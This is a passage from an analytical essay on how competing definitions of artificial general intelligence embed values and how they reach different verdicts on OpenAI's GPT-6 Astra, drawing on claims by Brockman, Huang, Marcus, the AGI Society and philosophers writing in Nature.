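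Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the people AI affects to join the experts who build it in making these decisions, perhaps through citizens' assemblies. *We should not align quantitative measures with stakeholder values* argues that matching measures to the values of those affected doesn't make the measures legitimate. Whichever side is right, participation wouldn't make a definition independent of human interests. Only humans could take part, so the definition would still represent human values, though more fairly.

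The critics also object to conditional definitions because people leave the condition out. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* lists eight meanings of generality in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system can do, the variety of data it accepts and whether its performance surprises people. The paper warns of an "illusion of consensus", in which people appear to agree because they use the same term for different goals. It also describes "generality debt", which builds up when researchers rely on a tool's generality to put off deciding what it is for.

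This is a fair criticism of how people talk about AGI. When a company announces that it has built a general intelligence, readers supply their own idea of what "general" covers and also hear the term as praise. They would learn much more from "general relative to 44 office occupations." Stating what a system is general relative to would fix the problem, but only if the critics are wrong that values make a neutral description impossible.

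### Economic, human-centred or subjective?

The arguments about values can seem to support three different conclusions about every definition of intelligence: that it is economic, that it is human-centred, and that it is subjective.

These arguments give almost no support to the claim that every definition of intelligence contains economic values. A thick concept can involve moral, aesthetic or practical values unrelated to wages, and the Kpelle example of the wise man is not about a job. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues treat economic value as one of several things that definitions of AGI may emphasise. Hanna and Bender come closest to the economic conclusion, but their evidence concerns only companies that hope to profit from AGI.

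Every definition of intelligence is human-centred in the weak sense that people write it for human reasons, but so is seismology, because people study earthquakes for human reasons. A better test is whether a machine's score could change when people's interests change and the definition stays fixed. If people lost their taste for puzzle games, the weights in *AI GameStore* would change, and a machine's score could change with them. The machine's universal intelligence would not change if the reference machine stayed the same, although people might stop caring about that measure.

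*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* nevertheless gives universal intelligence as an example of presuming value-neutrality. The paper doesn't identify which part of the formula contains the values. The reference machine is the best candidate, because researchers tend to choose one that suits what they want agents for, and a ranking based on an arbitrary machine would interest few people. This supports the more modest claim that any definition people have reason to care about will reflect something they value. That claim is almost a tautology, and it doesn't rule out a definition free of human interests.

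"Subjective" is also ambiguous, since it can mean either relative to a choice or a matter of opinion. Leike and Hutter applied the word to universal intelligence, and Chollet to the relative value of different scopes. But a result that depends on a choice of weights isn't necessarily a matter of opinion, because once the weights are chosen, the result follows by arithmetic.

The word fits better when neither of two minds dominates and someone asks which is more intelligent without specifying a scope or weighting. People with different values can then reasonably give different answers, but those answers aren't necessarily equally good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cognitivist philosophers think that value judgments express beliefs, which can be true or false. If they are right, a definition could contain values and still be objectively better than its rivals.

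## How do the definitions judge the same machine?

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He didn't say what Astra was general relative to. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reported that he thought "we're there" but left readers to decide for themselves.

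Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". To a question about whether the launch amounted to an official declaration of AGI, he replied that no contract depended on the word any more, and he described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) took this to mean that AGI had become a marketing term.

Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia made the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that these interests don't make the claim false. A bigger problem is that nobody can check the claim. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But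 It’s Just Barely Competent* reports.

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. The Next Web, however, says Brockman used the Charter's definition, which it gives as "systems generally smarter than humans". The Charter's definition instead requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, which is a different standard. "Generally smarter" also leaves open which tasks count and which humans the system has to beat.

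### Astra and the proposed tests

The AGI Society, which has a conference and journal on AGI, compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the years. Besides Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter, it lists scores that OpenAI reported, from 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench to 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. These scores don't settle whether Astra is AGI, because researchers have not agreed how high a score AGI requires on any of these tests, or how much each test should count.

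Many of the older proposals come closer to a yes-or-no answer, but there is less evidence about Astra. For Turing's imitation game, the AGI Society has evidence only from earlier GPT models. Astra could probably do at least as well, though a company might train a newer and more capable model to make it obvious that it is a machine.

The society also relies on earlier models for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must originate something its designers can't explain from its design. A machine can pass this test by being creative or just by being hard to understand. Marcus complains that outsiders know little about how Astra works, and such obscurity would make the test easier to pass.

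Other tests on the society's list require a body. Astra works through a computer, so it would need to be connected to a robot to pass Wozniak's test, which is to walk into a stranger's kitchen and make coffee. Nilsson's employment test includes the jobs of dishwasher and roofer's helper. The Charter's standard doesn't require a body for every task, but EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra and regards the economic question as open.

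The answer also depends on which machine is being judged. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that an internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, and that the company had then used Astra to formalise and verify it. The AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with what several systems did. If we credited one machine with everything its maker's other machines could do, a collection of narrow programs could count as general.

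### Ten tasks

At the end of 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, made a bet about ten tasks. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film and learning almost any new video game to writing Pulitzer-calibre books and Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries. According to the AGI Society, the two men regarded success on at least eight as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. On the day Astra launched, Marcus wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. He called Astra impressive but expected it to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

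Forrester, a consultancy that thinks AGI has arrived but is "barely competent", objects that several of the ten tasks look more like superintelligence. The scoring supports this objection, because someone who could do everything on the list except win a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel would score seven and miss the threshold of eight. Nearly everyone alive would miss it. The test is still useful as a sufficient condition, since a machine that did eight of these things would be very broad, but failing it shows little about whether a machine is as general as an ordinary person.

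Marcus also co-authored *A Definition of AGI*, which compares machines with a well-educated adult. Forrester accuses him of moving the goalposts by switching to the ten tasks. Other definitions have become less demanding. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes how most of the field narrowed AGI from any human task, including fixing a car, to tasks people do at a computer, as progress in robotics fell behind progress in computing. More recently, some definitions have narrowed it again, to most of the economically valuable computer tasks. Each narrowing gives Astra a better chance of qualifying, even though its abilities haven't changed.

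### The argument in *Nature*

Earlier in 2026, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in *Nature* that existing AI systems were already generally intelligent. They start from a common informal definition, on which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. In the passages that Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes, they accept that there is no "bright line" and that any exact threshold is arbitrary. They think we can still recognise clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

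Their main argument is that we should judge language models by the same standard we use for people. We judge other people's intelligence by how they talk, behave and solve problems, without looking inside their heads. No single test is decisive, but the evidence accumulates. They argue that we now have more evidence of this kind for language models than we usually require for a person, so we should conclude that the models are intelligent too.

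The four researchers then reject several further requirements:

- **Autonomy:** An oracle that answered accurately, but only when asked, would still be intelligent.
- **A body:** People would call an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio, and Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence.
- **Efficient learning:** A chess master who needed ten years to reach a certain standard is as good at chess as one who needed a year.
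- **Freedom from hallucination:** Models make things up, but people also have false memories and assert them confidently.

They also reply to the objection that language models have no model of the world. In their view, having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different.

Philosophers who commented on Daily Nous were mostly unconvinced. Daniel Story noticed that the four define general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismiss the requirement that it have a body as anthropocentric. They could answer that controlling a body isn't a cognitive task, which would make their position consistent. But that would be a choice about what to count as intelligence, and it wouldn't show that people who include movement are biased.

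The chess example doesn't settle much either. The two masters are equally good at chess, but anyone looking for the more gifted student would surely pick the one who needed only a year. The example shows that slow learners can be just as skilled as fast ones, but Chollet would disagree that they can be just as intelligent.

Tim Maudlin objected to judging intelligence by behaviour alone. A large enough table of stored answers could pass any typed test, yet nobody would call the table intelligent. How a system produces its answers is therefore relevant evidence. Similarly, a glance is enough to recognise fruit in a shop unless we know that people have been making convincing imitations. Maudlin seems right about evidence. A good exam answer from a model that has read thousands of similar answers is weaker evidence of intelligence than the same answer from a student. The difference shrinks when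 the problems are new, because stored answers then help little.

Kenny Easwaran pointed out that the four researchers begin their argument by assuming that people have general intelligence. They set aside the view that nobody has it because they consider that view too disconnected from most discussion of AI. But Gopnik and LeCun both hold it, and LeCun is an AI researcher. The argument can therefore show at most that language models have general intelligence if people do.

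### General since 2023, or not yet

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had gone further in 2023. They argued that much weaker language models were already general because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas still thinks so, and told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language". He suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task, because a model has to learn a great deal about the world to predict the next word in any text, and people can then ask it to do an open-ended set of things. On this view, language models were already general, and Astra raised the level of their generality.

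In humans, though, language and reasoning are separable. People who lose their language through brain damage can often still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that the two are not so cleanly separated in language models. Even so, a system that can receive any request can't necessarily carry it out, and his view makes generality depend mainly on the ability to receive requests.

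Two researchers who championed AGI long before the big companies still don't call Astra AGI. Goertzel has used it and finds that it only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first complaint on its own would be an odd objection to human-level intelligence, since a machine that could do everything Goertzel can would meet most human standards. But he didn't say that Astra could do everything he can, and his complaint about creativity suggests that he thinks it can't.

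Joscha Bach criticizes how models learn. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet, or use huge amounts of computing power to answer the simplest question. It would read far less than people do and learn much better. Few people could meet that standard, since it is set above human ability. A weaker standard, requiring a machine to learn from about as much text as a person does, would still exclude language models.

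### A framework for judging definitions

Aguilera Briones tries to bring some order to this by scoring the definitions instead of the machines. He asks whether a definition

1. can be turned into a test,
2. requires breadth,
3. states whether a system must set its own goals,
4. specifies the standard of comparison, and
5. stays stable over time.

Each answer is low, partial or high, and he doesn't add them up. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check it and who can change it.

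He sorts definitions into five groups by what they count as an achievement, and adds the sceptical position that the term shouldn't be used to judge systems at all. He then applies them to the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| Family | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| Better performance than people | AGI |
| Replacing paid workers | Undetermined without evidence from the labour market |
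| Levels of capability, as in Morris and colleagues' grid | Not AGI |
| Psychological test profile | Not AGI |
| Efficiency of learning | Not AGI |
| Sceptical position | No verdict |

The definition under which the machine counts as generally intelligent also has the weakest scores on the five criteria. It scores low on breadth, goals and the standard of comparison, because whoever makes the claim can choose both the tasks and the people the machine is compared with. The Charter's definition gets "partial" on all five.

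The "yes" is not very surprising, since the claim already assumes that better performance on many tasks is enough. Aguilera Briones wrote the performance definition himself by combining commonly expressed views, so its low scores don't show that any particular researcher holds a bad definition. He did the scoring alone and says that others need to repeat it. His evidence is from 2024 and 2025, when the best entry in the ARC competition solved 24 per cent of the private problems. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 weaken the case for the "no" on learning, although ARC Prize doesn't call Astra an AGI.

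His criteria suit one purpose, reaching a public verdict that interested parties can't easily manipulate. He accepts that a definition meant to trigger early safety measures should allow more false alarms, and that one meant for forecasting should track measurable trends. A definition could therefore do badly by his criteria and still be the right one for another purpose.

### What the disagreements are about

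Here is how some of these standards apply to Astra, on the evidence available around its launch.

| Standard | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas: open-ended tasks set in language | Much weaker models qualified | Yes |
| The four researchers in *Nature*: almost all human cognitive tasks | Earlier models qualified, in their view | Yes |
| OpenAI Charter: most economically valuable work | No GDPval result from OpenAI | Open |
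| ARC Prize: any skill a human can acquire, as efficiently | Near-perfect score on one set of games | Not shown |
| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten tasks | No known successes | Not shown |
| Bach: learns better than people from less text | Needs far more text than a person | No |
| Wozniak: makes coffee in a stranger's home | No body | No |

Only some of these verdicts depend on unknown facts about Astra. One is whether it can do any of the ten tasks. Another is whether its success at unfamiliar games carries over to messier problems, which Marcus doubts. Naming a definition would determine which experiments to run, but it wouldn't answer either question. It also wouldn't show whether a high score on one test predicts success on another, which depends on whether a model's abilities share a common cause, as in Epoch AI's "deep" world.

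The coffee test raises a question of scope. One person may say that Astra is general relative to computer work, and another that it isn't general relative to everything people do. Both can be right, and both know that Astra has no hands. Once they say which definition they're using, they no longer disagree about the machine, though they may still disagree about which scope a law or contract should use.

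Weighting is harder to see because most people who made claims about Astra never stated any weights. Someone impressed by 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath and someone put off by 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench may accept both figures and the same list of tasks. If they stated their weights, they could calculate whether they disagreed about the overall result.

Forrester and Marcus disagree mostly about what level of ability counts as AGI. According to Agüera y Arcas, many people who say "AGI" now mean what he would call superintelligence, so they can reject his claim about 2023 without disputing any fact about the models of the time. A definition that stated the level as a number would end that dispute. "Almost all cognitive tasks" isn't precise enough, because two people could accept it and still disagree about a machine that does 93 per cent of them.

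Bach and the four researchers in *Nature* disagree about whether to measure what a system can do or how it learned to do it. They could settle this by using a separate term for each, since a system can be broadly skilled but learn poorly. Separate terms would not resolve Maudlin's objection. He could agree that Astra met every behavioural definition on the list and still deny that it was intelligent, because he thinks intelligence also depends on how a system produces its answers. To apply his standard, we would need to know how Astra works and how similar that is to what happens in a human brain, and neither is well understood.
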